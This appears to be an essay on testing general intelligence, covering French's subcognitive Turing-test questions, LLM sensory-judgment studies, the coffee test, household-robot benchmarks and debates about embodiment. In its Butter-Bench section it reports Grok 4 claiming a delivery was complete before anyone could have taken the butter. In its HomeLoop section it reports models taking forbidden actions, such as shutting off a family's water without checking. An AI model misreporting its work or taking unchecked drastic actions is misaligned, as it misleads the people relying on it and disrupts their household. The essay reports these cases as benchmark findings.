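He tells a story about two philosophers who try to define flight on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. One suggests moving through the air, but a thrown pebble does that. They also reject staying aloft, which clouds and balloons do, and having wings and feathers, which penguins have. They give up on a definition and invent a test in which they watch two radar screens, one tracking a real seagull and the other an inventor's machine. If they can never tell which is which, they certify that the machine can fly.

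Bullets and soap bubbles rightly fail the seagull test, but so do helicopters, jet aircraft, bats, hummingbirds and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere. The test detects only flight as a Nordic seagull does it, although the philosophers can say that they never meant a failure to prove anything. French says that the Turing test likewise detects only intelligence as people have it. He adds that it gives only a pass or a fail, although intelligence comes in degrees, with dogs having more than sparrows and less than eight-year-old children.

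The comparison works only if an intelligent machine really would behave differently enough to be caught. French argued that it would, because an interrogator could ask what he called subcognitive questions. These are questions whose answers depend on the unconscious associations that people build up by living. He gave several kinds:

- **Invented words.** How plausible is "Flugblogs" as the name of a breakfast cereal, or "Flugly" as a child's name for a teddy bear? French thinks "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a cereal because it calls up "ugh", "thug" and "blob". "Flugly" suits a teddy bear because it calls up "snugly" and "cuddly", and the "ugly" in it recalls the Ugly Duckling.
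- **Odd comparisons.** How good are dry leaves as hiding places, or radios as musical instruments? French would give a radio 3 or 4 out of 10, since it makes sounds and people listen to it.
- **Reaction times.** People recognise "butter" as a word faster if they have just seen "bread". An interrogator could time both players on many such pairs.

The interrogator first asks a sample of people from the human player's culture her questions. She then asks both players the same questions and picks as the human the player whose answers are closer to the sample's average.

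With enough questions, this method can reliably detect a small difference between the human and the machine. Suppose the human player's answer is closer to the average on 55% of questions and the machine's on 45%, and that the questions are independent. An interrogator who asks one question and picks the closer player will be right 55% of the time. If she picks the player who is closer more often, she will be right about 84% of the time with 100 questions and more than 99.9% of the time with 1,000, even though the machine is just as intelligent in the longer tests.

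French argues that banning such questions would not help because they can't be separated from ordinary ones. Questions about jokes, poems and advertising slogans all depend on the same associations. In one of Turing's own examples, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's sonnet.

The interrogator also can't keep the players' bodies from affecting the test. French imagines someone exactly like other people except that their eyes are on their knees. Crawling, cycling and wearing long trousers would be so different for this person that their associations would differ too, and the test would detect this. A later paper, *Peeking behind the screen* (French, 2000), describes typed questions that test the body directly. In one, the players press their palms together, fold down both middle fingers so that the knuckles touch, and try to move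 the other fingers apart one pair at a time. People find that their ring fingers won't separate. Another question is whether a mouthful of cola feels more like cold soup or like a foot waking up after going numb. Everyone French asked chose the foot.

French admits that people from other cultures and people with disabilities would also fail these questions. This is the clearest evidence that the questions do not measure general intelligence, since many intelligent people would get them wrong.

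He considered associations relevant to intelligence, arguing that any intelligent system needs a large network of overlapping concepts to see one thing as another. Someone who hasn't eaten for ten days, for example, might see shoes as food. But the network does not have to be the human one.

French claimed that the Turing test measures how human a system is, not how intelligent it is. He also claimed that only something that has lived a human life, in a human body, could pass. A machine without a body that learned to imitate people perfectly would disprove the second claim, but the first could still be true.

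### Answers from counting words

In *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, Turney (2001) accepted the first claim and tried to refute the second. His program had no body and no experience. It used AltaVista, a search engine that indexed about 350 million web pages, to count how often words appeared near one another.

The program was originally designed to find synonyms. To choose a synonym for "levied", it calculated what share of the pages containing each candidate word also had "levied" nearby. For "imposed" the share was 2,299 pages out of 1,147,535, or about 0.2%. For "believed" it was 80 out of 2,246,982, more than fifty times smaller, so the program chose "imposed". It scored 74% on 80 questions from a test of English as a foreign language. Applicants from non-English-speaking countries to American colleges averaged 64.5%.

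Turney put some of French's questions to the program in the same way. "Flugly" was too rare to search for, so he searched for words beginning with "Flu". In each group of three, the program rated the lowest share 1 and the highest 10, and placed the third in between.

| Item | Pages mentioning it | Pages with a match nearby | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Flugly" for a glamorous actress | 12,216 | 1 | 1 |
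| "Flugly" for an accountant in a film | 21,682 | 4 | 2 |
| "Flugly" for a teddy bear | 508,833 | 421 | 10 |
| Banana peels as musical instruments | 2,998 | 1 | 1 |
| Radios as musical instruments | 1,006,207 | 1,253 | 4 |
| Coconut shells as musical instruments | 1,880 | 5 | 10 |

These rankings look human, and Turney's informal survey of people supported them, but the program had very little evidence for them. The only match for the actress was a page about a milk advertising campaign, which matched because it contained the word "Fluid". The program rated the smells of a wet bath towel and a hospital corridor at 5 out of 10 only because it found no evidence either way and 5 was the default.

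French and Labiouse (2001), in *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions*, tried the program on new questions, and it did badly. It rated lawyers as slimeballs at 1.06 and lawyers as kangaroos at 1.17, while 26 American undergraduates thought slimeballs a much better fit. They then had it rate ten men's names and ten women's names, first for a father and then for a mother. The two sets of ratings were almost identical, with "John" top in both. "Father" and "mother" tend to appear on the same pages, so counting nearby words could not distinguish them.

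The mistake about "John" is more serious than a strange opinion about hospital corridors. A visitor who had never met an English name might also suggest John for a mother, but would stop after hearing that John is a man's name. Turney's program had no way to use that fact, so telling it would not have helped. The mistake showed that it could not handle a simple relation between concepts, an ability that matters in almost every domain. A wrong answer about a smell might show only that a system has never smelled anything. An examiner can partly separate the two kinds of question by supplying the missing facts and asking again, although French thought that nobody could separate them.

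French and Labiouse also argued that a clever interrogator could unmask the program, however well it performed, as long as any difference between it and people remained. She would try out her questions on the program beforehand and keep only those it didn't answer like a person. But she could also pick out people from a particular country by keeping only the questions they tend to answer unusually, and she would have learned nothing about their intelligence.

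### What models have learned about the senses

Turney's program is now mainly of historical interest, since LLMs learn much more from text than which words appear together. Researchers can also use LLMs to measure how much of people's sensory experience can be recovered from what they write. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, compare the problem to visiting a planet whose inhabitants have gone, leaving only a huge archive of text.

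Researchers asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar pairs of sensations are in pitch, loudness, colour, spoken consonants, taste and timbre, the quality that makes a violin sound different from a flute. The models received only written descriptions, such as hex codes for colours, which are the strings of letters and digits used in web design. Each prompt also contained three examples with human ratings.

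The researchers then calculated the correlation between the models' ratings and people's, where 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no relation. The best model reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colour and loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Marjieh and colleagues had collected the pitch and consonant data themselves, so the models could not have memorised them. For these data, they also measured how well one half of the human group predicted the other half, which gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4 therefore predicted people's average judgments about as well as other people did. It also rated notes an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do.

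Some of this may need little knowledge of experience. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue in a colour, so a model could estimate similarity partly by arithmetic. Arithmetic does not explain another of their results, in which GPT-4 named colours in Russian. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and GPT-4 divided the colours much as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same as in English. It still made some odd choices, such as picking turquoise in English as the main name for 46 of 330 colours, when people picked it for 15.

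The models did less well on questions about what people do with their bodies. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some people rated qualities such as how exciting a word is or how easy it is to picture. Others rated how much they experience the thing through each of six senses, or through actions of five parts of the body. For "flower", the questions include how much one experiences it by smelling and by moving one's torso. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words.

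Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no sign of such a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for qualities not directly tied to the senses or movement, 4 of 24 for the senses, and 2 of 20 for movement. The six sensory and movement comparisons with no sign of a shortfall all involved GPT-4.

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives more detail on the two OpenAI models. Both models' ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant a word is had correlations above 0.9 with people's ratings. For use of the foot or leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4. For vision, it rose from 0.27 to 0.76. GPT-4 had learned from pictures as well as text, and its gains were largest on qualities closely related to sight, which suggests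 that the pictures helped. But GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in ways that OpenAI had not disclosed, and Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 had improved no more on colour than on pitch or taste.

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, in two ways. In the first, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly they relate a word to taste, emotion or their own movement. The best model's ratings had a correlation of about 0.76 with people's ratings, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people. Larger models generally did better.

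In the second method, which was closer to free association, the models read an abstract noun and listed four properties or situations that came to mind, following instructions originally written for human participants. The researchers sorted the answers into categories: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. For each word, they compared how often each category came up in the models' answers and in people's. No model's correlation with people exceeded 0.37, while the estimated correlation between groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and they resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

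So the models contain a good deal of information about how people connect words with experience, but in free responses they do not use it as people do. Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside Google's Gemma models and found patterns of activity corresponding to categories such as the social and the sensory. Strengthening one of these patterns made the model list more properties of that kind.

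Free association would be very useful to French's interrogator for telling a machine from a person, but it would not help her measure intelligence. Larger, more capable models were not reliably closer to people on this task than smaller, weaker ones. If a system can become much better at mathematics, programming and conversation without its score changing, the score probably measures something other than intelligence.

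### Passing for a person

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025), reports the experiment in which GPT-4.5 passed for human 73% of the time. (Benjamin Bergen is not the Leon Bergen who co-wrote the *Nature* article.) The interrogators were university students and paid online volunteers. Each exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person. GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a rather introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, passed for human 56% of the time. ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, passed 23% of the time.

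Turing predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the machine after five minutes. The interrogators who faced GPT-4.5 were right only 27% of the time, so his prediction was met roughly 25 years later than he expected.

Unlike the interrogator French had in mind, these interrogators had little time and no prepared list of questions with average human answers to compare. The result therefore does not refute his claim that a careful interrogator could always unmask a machine that had not lived a human life. The free-association results suggest that such an interrogator might still succeed, although the models in that study were not trying to pass for people and might have done better if they had been.

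Without instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 passed for human only 36% of the time, about half as often as with them. The instructions, which included using slang, presumably did not double its general intelligence, so the score is hard to interpret as a level of intelligence. The actual people also seemed human less often than GPT-4.5 did when it played the character, but it would be strange to conclude that they were less intelligent.

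According to *Turing cycles*, Chen and his co-authors argue that Turing would have accepted current AI as intelligent. He might well have, since he thought passing his test was enough. But French thought a pass would be convincing partly because a machine would need to have lived like a person to achieve it. LLMs have weakened that reason, because people have written a great deal about baking bread, falling off bicycles and waking up with a numb foot, and a model can learn from these accounts what a person would probably answer. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the system has had the experience.

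A system that fails such questions may still have learned something real. Marjieh and colleagues mention research suggesting that people who have been blind from birth can understand colours well through language. Someone who has never seen orange can know from other people's descriptions that it is closer to red than to blue. Blind people have other senses, though, so this leaves open whether a mind could manage with none.

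French's published examples are now less useful even for catching machines, because his papers, including the answer to the finger puzzle, may be in a model's training data. A question about a newly invented word would work better. To judge how well the word suits a breakfast cereal, a system has to combine what it knows about sounds, meanings and products in a case nobody has written about. This is a small test of the ability to handle something new, which is part of general intelligence. An examiner interested in that ability would give credit for a sensible, well-reasoned judgment, even if most people would have given a different rating.

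## Making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen

Turing hid the players from the interrogator so that the interrogator would judge only their minds. The coffee test, which people often attribute to Steve Wozniak, also requires physical skill. In the version given by Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee.

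Most of the difficulty comes from the stranger's home. If the kitchen never changed, engineers could program every movement in advance, as they do for robots that weld the same joint on thousands of cars. In a strange house the machine has to do several different things:

- **Find things.** It needs the kitchen, the coffee, a filter and a mug, and some of them are behind closed doors.
- **Work out an unknown machine.** It has to guess from the shape, the buttons and its knowledge of other coffee makers where the water goes and how to start the brew.
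- **Plan.** The filter goes in before the coffee, and the jug has to be in place before the water runs.
- **Recover from mistakes.** The tank may be empty, or a lid may not have closed.
- **Move its hands.** It has to open cupboards, lift one paper filter off a stack and pour without spilling.

Moving the hands is motor work, and the other four parts of the task are mostly cognitive. A single pass or fail result doesn't show which part went wrong. Suppose a robot succeeds 90% of the time at each of those four parts and 50% of the time at moving its hands, and that the parts are independent. It will make coffee in 0.9⁴ × 0.5, or about 33%, of its attempts. Perfect thinking would raise that to 50%. Perfect hands would raise it to 66%, so the hands are the robot's biggest weakness. It would still fail about a third of the time because of errors in the other parts.

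To score the parts separately, a tester has to change one and keep the others the same. The machine could give spoken instructions to a person who follows them literally and adds nothing. People who can't move their arms do much the same when they talk a visitor through making coffee, and nobody concludes that they don't know how. A tester could also have a person control the robot, to see how much anyone could do with it. Or the test could require less movement. In one part of *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a household test, a robot only has to touch the objects that need attention, so a weak grip doesn't lower its score for noticing them.

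### Why easy tasks make tempting tests

Moravec's paradox dates from the 1980s, when roboticists noticed that computers could play checkers and solve intelligence-test problems at an adult level, but could not see and move as well as a one-year-old. Evolution has had the most time to improve skills like seeing and moving, so people use them without conscious effort and think of them as simple. Lifting a mug feels easy, but the brain has to judge its distance, weight and slipperiness before the fingers close.

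The coffee test is useful because no text on the internet describes where a particular family keeps its filters, so a machine can't pass with a memorized answer. Critics of AI also like everyday chores because a system that can prove theorems but can't find the coffee seems to lack something basic. That reason is weaker. If people find a chore easy because evolution gave them special equipment for it, a machine may fail only because it lacks that equipment, just as people do at echolocation.

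Training a robot for a particular task can enable it to do very delicate work. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI models for robots, published a post named after Moravec's paradox. The post reported that the company had solved very difficult manipulation tasks by fine-tuning its model, or giving it extra training, for each one. *Where Autonomy Works*, a review by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the average success rate on these tasks at around 52%. In one task, a robot unlocked a door with a key. It oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole, which suggested to Rivière and Denain that the company had trained it on that very lock, and a stranger's door would have a different lock.

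### Physical work in definitions of AGI

In 1970, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke, and he gave no sign that he considered greasing a car a different kind of achievement. According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, AGI at first covered physical activities such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field turned to narrower definitions as robotics fell behind.

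Two of the best-known recent definitions of AGI leave out most physical work. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades a system by how many kinds of task it can do and how well. It counts physical skills toward generality but does not require them. *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores ten cognitive domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, so being able to carry a cup would not raise a system's score. OpenAI's definition, by contrast, refers to "most economically valuable work". Cooks, plumbers and nurses do such work with their hands, so whether a system needs hands depends on how much of the economy "most" covers.

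Goldfeder and colleagues think it is arbitrary to leave physical tasks out of a definition meant to be general. They object to Hassabis's phrase "any cognitive task that humans can do" because it seems to exclude tasks like locomotion. They also cite the coffee test against Chen and colleagues, as a reminder that language alone isn't enough for intelligence and that people adapt well to unfamiliar places.

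The history supports their suspicion, since the field dropped chores at about the time they were proving difficult. But psychologists were leaving running and lifting out of human intelligence tests long before chatbots existed, so the distinction between physical and cognitive ability wasn't invented to defend them.

### Daniel Story's objection

Chen and colleagues say that requiring a body for general intelligence shows an anthropocentric bias. They argue that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence".

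Story had this passage in mind when he called their definition shifty in the comments on Daily Nous. If human abilities set the standard for AGI, a critic who points out that LLMs can't do motor tasks is only applying that standard. Story accepts that the alien might be intelligent, but he denies that it would have AGI by their definition, because it would lack motor control, which he counts among people's core cognitive abilities. Will Conner, another commenter, makes the related point that the example shows only that people would call the alien intelligent, and general intelligence may require more.

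The best reply to Story is that Chen and colleagues' definition included the word "cognitive" from the start. They never said that AGI must do everything people do, so they didn't change the definition when they later set motor skills aside. This reply works only if cognitive tasks can be distinguished from motor tasks and making coffee is mostly a motor task.

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common robot design that separates planning from movement. An LLM does the planning, and a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a short instruction, such as "pick up the mug", into movements of the arm and fingers. Engineers can replace either model and keep the other.

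The model that controls the robot's movements also needs some cognitive ability. It must recognise a mug and work out which one the instruction refers to, and developers often build it from a model that has already learned from pictures and text. Planning also depends on what the hands can do, since someone with shaky hands is wise to fill the jug only halfway. In one *RobotAgentBench* test, someone moves the coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. The robot has to notice, stop and aim again, and it is hard to say how much of that is cognitive.

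Some difficulties are still clearly cognitive, such as understanding that a red light means an empty tank, while others are clearly physical, such as having fingers too thick to separate two paper filters. Chen and colleagues can therefore fairly leave out strength and dexterity, but they can't leave out finding things, working out machines and recovering from mistakes just because these happen in a kitchen. Story is right about those parts of the test, and researchers can measure an LLM's performance on them.

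### A robot with no arms

Sharrock and colleagues at the company Andon Labs measured it with a robot too simple to need the second model. The robot was a small wheeled machine with a camera and a laser scanner but no arms, and its job was to deliver butter. An LLM chose one action at a time, such as driving a certain distance, turning, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending someone a message. The robot's own software handled the steering.

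Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. Three people also did the tasks by controlling the same robot through a web page. The average column is the simple mean of the six models' scores.

| Task | Best model | Average model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages near the entrance | 100% | 63% | 100% |
| Pick out the bag likely to contain butter | 80% | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the user has moved, and ask where they are | 0% | 0% | 100% |
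| Wait until the user confirms taking the butter | 20% | 10% | 67% |
| Split a long route into short stages | 60% | 20% | 100% |
| Make the whole delivery within 15 minutes | 40% | 27% | 100% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall score of any model, succeeding in 12 of 30 attempts (40%), while people averaged 95%. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 11 times, and with so few attempts, the order of the leading models means little. The gap between models and people is much too large to explain by the small number of attempts, although the human average comes from only three people.

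The robot can't be the cause of the gap, because people succeeded with it. They had the same tools as the models, didn't know the tasks or the layout in advance, and used an interface designed to be easy for LLMs. Better wheels wouldn't have fixed the models' mistakes either. Grok 4 reported that it had delivered the butter and drove away six seconds later, before anyone could have taken it. Claude turned back and forth to get a better view of the bags until it decided that it was lost.

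Some of the individual scores are misleading. The researchers judged that Claude's 60% for planning routes was mostly luck, because its failed attempts happened to make the robot drift round a corner towards the kitchen. But Claude scored 0% for finding the butter even though, in the attempt where it got lost, it had identified the right bag as a likely one and was trying to check it. Training for robots didn't help either, as a version of Gemini that Google had tuned for reasoning about physical spaces scored 27%.

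The most worrying result is the zero for noticing that the user had moved. The camera showed that nobody was where the map placed the user. A system that relies on its description of a place over what it can see will have trouble finding coffee that someone has moved.

### Astra in charge of a house

Those models date from 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, and Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed. It noted that Huang had not given a definition of AGI or a test for it.

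The results the society describes for Astra cover reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science, professional work and interactive puzzles, all of which a system can do through a screen. The society's list of proposed tests also includes the coffee test, robots acting on their own in open settings, and self-driving cars, which lie outside those fields. Another test on the list, the Robot Student Test, would require a machine to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The society says that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions. The lack of direct evaluation isn't evidence that Astra would fail, but its results on screen-based tasks can't show that it would pass.

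Since then, researchers have put Astra in charge of household robots, mainly in simulation. *HomeLoop* (ElMallah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a house with cameras, networked devices and a robot with a humanoid upper body on wheels. The simulation's software finds a route, opens doors on the way and calculates the angles of the arm, so the AI model mainly has to decide what to do.

Many of the 20 tasks begin with an ambiguous alarm. A smoke alarm might mean that a pan is about to catch fire or is already burning, that someone is frying dinner, or that the sensor is faulty. Checking the cause before acting takes time, and in one task the oil ignites 170 seconds after the alarm unless the model turns off the stove.

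Astra scored highest of six models, at 61.9% overall, and fully succeeded at 12 of the 20 tasks in each of two runs. Across the models, failures from taking a forbidden action were more than twice as common as failures from omitting a necessary one. Astra and two others switched off the stove or the water supply before looking through any camera, even when nothing was wrong. Turning off the stove first is easier to excuse than cutting off a family's water without checking the cameras, because a cautious person might also do it and apologise to the cook afterwards. Part of the lost score therefore reflects the designers' view of how bad it is to interrupt a meal.

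Conditions in a real kitchen also keep changing while an agent thinks. ElMallah and colleagues describe an earlier simulation of fires, floods and wind in which GPT-4 was the best agent when the simulation paused while it thought. When other researchers let the hazards keep spreading during that time, GPT-4 did worse on average than a program following fixed rules.

Mao and colleagues used Astra as the planner for a robot that also had to handle objects. They found that models trained only to move a robot could manipulate things but struggled to work out what needed doing. Adding a planner improved performance substantially, and results depended on the quality of both the planner and the model that moved the arm. The systems performed worse in trials with a real robot, but their ranking stayed broadly the same. However, all 50 simulated layouts started from one real home, so they varied less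 than 50 strangers' houses would.

### Robots with hands in unfamiliar homes

In February 2026 Rivière and Denain found that robots could tidy rooms and fold laundry in homes not in their training data. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Robots were much worse at cooking. Apart from specialised kitchen appliances, no robot had made pasta or a salad, and where robots did cook, people had often peeled and cut the ingredients beforehand. Rivière and Denain listed unfamiliar appliance controls as an open problem, so a robot would probably struggle with a coffee maker it had not seen before.

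Two months later, *π0.7* (Physical Intelligence, 2026) described a model that could follow instructions in unseen environments, use various kitchen appliances and operate an espresso machine "out of the box". That phrase means that the model had no extra training for the task, not that the espresso machine was unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence says the model shows the first signs of recombining skills from different tasks to solve new problems, such as using a new appliance.

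Its main example is a robot that had to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The blog Live in the Future reports that air fryers appeared in the training data only twice, once when a robot pushed one closed and once when a robot put a plastic bottle inside one. According to Business Ghana's *Physical Intelligence, a hot robotics startup*, the robot succeeded in only 5% of attempts in an early experiment. A researcher named Shi said that "sometimes the failure mode is not on the robot or on the model," and that the success rate rose to 95% after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task.

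Better instructions alone raised the robot's success rate from 5% to 95%, so its arm was evidently good enough. Someone who saw only the 5% result might have blamed the arm. But the 95% result doesn't show that the robot can do the cognitive part of the task, because people had worked out how to explain the fryer to it. In the coffee test, the machine has to work out the instructions itself, perhaps by using an LLM to write them.

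Physical Intelligence also had the model fold T-shirts with a two-armed industrial robot, although the company had no folding data for that robot. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* gives its success rate as 80%, which the company says matches that of experienced human operators controlling the robot for the first time. This comparison is much fairer than one with a person folding shirts by hand, because the model and the people used the same equipment.

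Developers ran these trials themselves, and other developers' results are less impressive. *From Foundation to Application* (2026) tested two robot models on long tasks, including one with a refrigerator. Both did worse when the robot started from a new position and the objects were unfamiliar. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), an earlier Physical Intelligence model got items ready for bedtime in 7 of 20 attempts. The developers' own best version, which they had trained on the tasks in the test, succeeded in 14. Independent testing is slow and expensive. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests of mobile robots take a great deal of time to build and run, and that most of the excitement is about robots handling objects.

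Each of these trials covers only part of the coffee test, and the parts that went well often had help from people, from training on similar scenes or from a simulator that moved the arm.

### Failing with a poor robot or a good one

Suppose a robot is so clumsy that people controlling it make coffee in only one of ten attempts. A model that understood kitchens as well as they do would fail about 90% of the time, and a model that understood nothing would fail every time. A failure would be only about 1.1 times as likely from the ignorant model, so it would barely help a tester tell which model they have. If people succeeded with the robot 95% of the time, the knowledgeable model would fail only about 5% of the time, and a failure would be about 20 times as likely from the ignorant model.

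Even when the robot is clumsy, a tester can learn from how it fails. If the gripper reaches for the right button and misses, the model has probably understood the coffee maker. If the robot presses the button while the tank is plainly empty, a better gripper wouldn't have helped.

If the good robot fails, the model probably caused the failure, but the problem might still be minor. A model that had never encountered a stovetop coffee pot might need only a sentence of explanation, as many people would. It would be much more serious if the model failed in house after house because it kept following its plan after the room had changed. Chen and colleagues couldn't dismiss that failure as a lack of motor skill, because the same robot would have made the coffee with a person at the controls.

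## Intelligence without a body

Some critics of AI think that a system that has never had a body, such as a language model, cannot have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues argue that this demand is anthropocentric in a short paragraph that a commenter on Daily Nous reproduces. Their three examples are an alien that communicates by radio, a brain in a vat, and the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move but whose intelligence nobody doubted.

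### Hawking, a brain in a vat and a radio alien

Hawking spent his last decades almost completely paralysed by motor neurone disease and communicated through a computer. His case shows that an adult can stop moving and remain a brilliant physicist. But Hawking was 21 when doctors diagnosed the disease, so he had already spent most of his life walking, writing and handling objects, and he could still see and hear afterwards. Will Conner, the commenter on Daily Nous, objects that Chen and colleagues seem to compare Hawking with a brain in a vat, although he had a body and ran his own life with the help of technology. Someone unable to move since birth would be a better example, but even that person would have senses.

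What the brain in the vat proves depends on its history. If surgeons took it from an adult, it is a more extreme version of Hawking, with a lifetime of memories from a body. If it grew in the vat while a computer sent it the signals a body would send, it has had a simulated body, which many people who think intelligence requires a body would accept as enough. Only a brain that had never received such signals would be a clear counterexample, and it is doubtful that this brain would be intelligent. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers says that a person born without any working senses, including the sense of their own body, would very likely never develop the ability to think. This is a significant concession, because Chalmers agrees with Chen and colleagues about whether machines need senses.

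The alien's listeners can't see whether it has a body. Chen and colleagues call it disembodied, but most people who imagine a voice from another planet probably picture a creature there. Tim Maudlin, who proposed the giant table of replies, says that good answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from a living being, even one made of silicon, because such a being presumably evolved somewhat as people did. Listeners may therefore credit the alien with intelligence partly because they assume it has a body.

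Suppose astronomers discovered that the signals came from a sealed box that had learned everything it knew from other civilisations' broadcasts. Some people would still call it intelligent. But the box is much like an LLM, so anyone who doubts that LLMs are intelligent would have the same doubts about the box.

The alien is more useful as an example of how people judge intelligence. They would call the alien intelligent after a long enough conversation, without asking for proof that it has a body. Someone who demands that proof from an LLM needs to explain why a body matters.

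### Feedback instead of limbs

As Conner understands the critics, they think general intelligence requires a system to receive feedback from its environment and adapt to it. Having a body is the usual way to do that, but in his reading they don't think flesh itself is special. He also considers the charge of anthropocentrism unfair, since many experts call some molluscs intelligent. According to Johnson, Chen and colleagues themselves mention a mollusc, the octopus, as an example of a creature that can do something people can't, because it can control its eight arms independently.

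Hawking easily meets Conner's requirement, because he asked colleagues questions, read their objections and changed his mind about physics. The brain in the vat meets it only if the signals it receives depend on what it does. The alien meets it if a conversation counts as an environment. That seems reasonable, because the alien can learn from a reply that it has misunderstood something.

An LLM that answers one question and stops gets no feedback, but one working as a coding agent writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. The error depends on what the program did, so the model can't remove it by describing the program differently. Conner's requirement therefore excludes some uses of LLMs and allows others, whether or not the model has limbs. But it can't be the only requirement, because a thermostat also responds to feedback.

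### Three claims about bodies

People who say that intelligence requires a body may be making any of three claims:

- A body is part of what intelligence is. If so, a system without a body isn't intelligent, however well it performs.
- A body is necessary for acquiring intelligence. A system could lose its body later and stay intelligent, just as a scar remains after the wound has closed.
- A body is the easiest route to intelligence. Engineers would then be wise to build robots, but a system that became intelligent in some other way would be no less intelligent.

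The first claim would disqualify every system that has no body, and the third would disqualify none. The second is harder to apply. Suppose a robot spent years learning about the world and engineers then copied everything it had learned onto a computer. The computer would have whatever intelligence the robot had, without ever having had a body. LLMs are a less direct case, because they learn from text written by people with bodies. The second claim might therefore be true in the sense that somebody has to have a body, though not necessarily the system itself.

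Hawking is evidence only against a version of the first claim that requires movement. He is no evidence against the second.

### The case for a body

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human understanding rests on practical know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle, that nobody could write down as a set of facts and rules. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks went further, arguing that intelligence needs only perception and action, and that an internal model of the world merely makes intelligence more practical to achieve (reported in Ma and Narayanan, *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, 2026).

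Dreyfus was criticising programs with hand-written rules. LLMs have no such rules, and they seem to have learned some of what he thought those programs lacked. Chalmers cites research suggesting that a model trained only on text needs surprisingly little further training to help control a body. He considers the possibility that the text had already given the model much of the background that know-how requires. This makes it more plausible that language can convey practical knowledge, although robots' results in unfamiliar kitchens suggest that a good deal of it is still missing.

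In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that the symbols in a computer can't get their meaning from other symbols alone and must be connected to the world. He called this the symbol grounding problem and compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who knew no Chinese could look up one word after another and never find out what any of them meant. Harnad thought the connection had to run through the senses, so that the word "red" gets its meaning from seeing red things.

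Harnad also proposed a harder version of Turing's test, the Total Turing Test. To pass, a machine must hold a conversation and do everything a person can do with real objects and people, indistinguishably from a person. Harnad suspected that a machine would need these physical abilities even to pass the typed test, because its words would otherwise have no meaning. GPT-4.5's success in five-minute conversations is weak evidence against this, but Harnad had much longer tests in mind.

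Passing the Total Turing Test would be impressive evidence of general intelligence, but failing it would prove very little, because Stephen Hawking would have failed in later life, and so would many other disabled people. French's objection to the typed test, that it detects only human intelligence, applies even more strongly to a test that also requires a machine to move as people do.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, argue that even abstract planning depends on a body. A robot can't plan a route without knowing whether it will fit under the ceiling and whether the floor will hold it, and a robot the size of a child needs a different route from one the size of a truck. They also reject treating movement as a matter for robotics and leaving it out of AGI, because researchers could remove vision and language in the same way, until only abstract reasoning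 was left. They say early AI research made this mistake and oversimplified the problem.

The planning example shows that a planner needs information about the body it directs, but not that the planner needs a body of its own. An architect, for example, can work out how much weight a floor will bear without standing on it.

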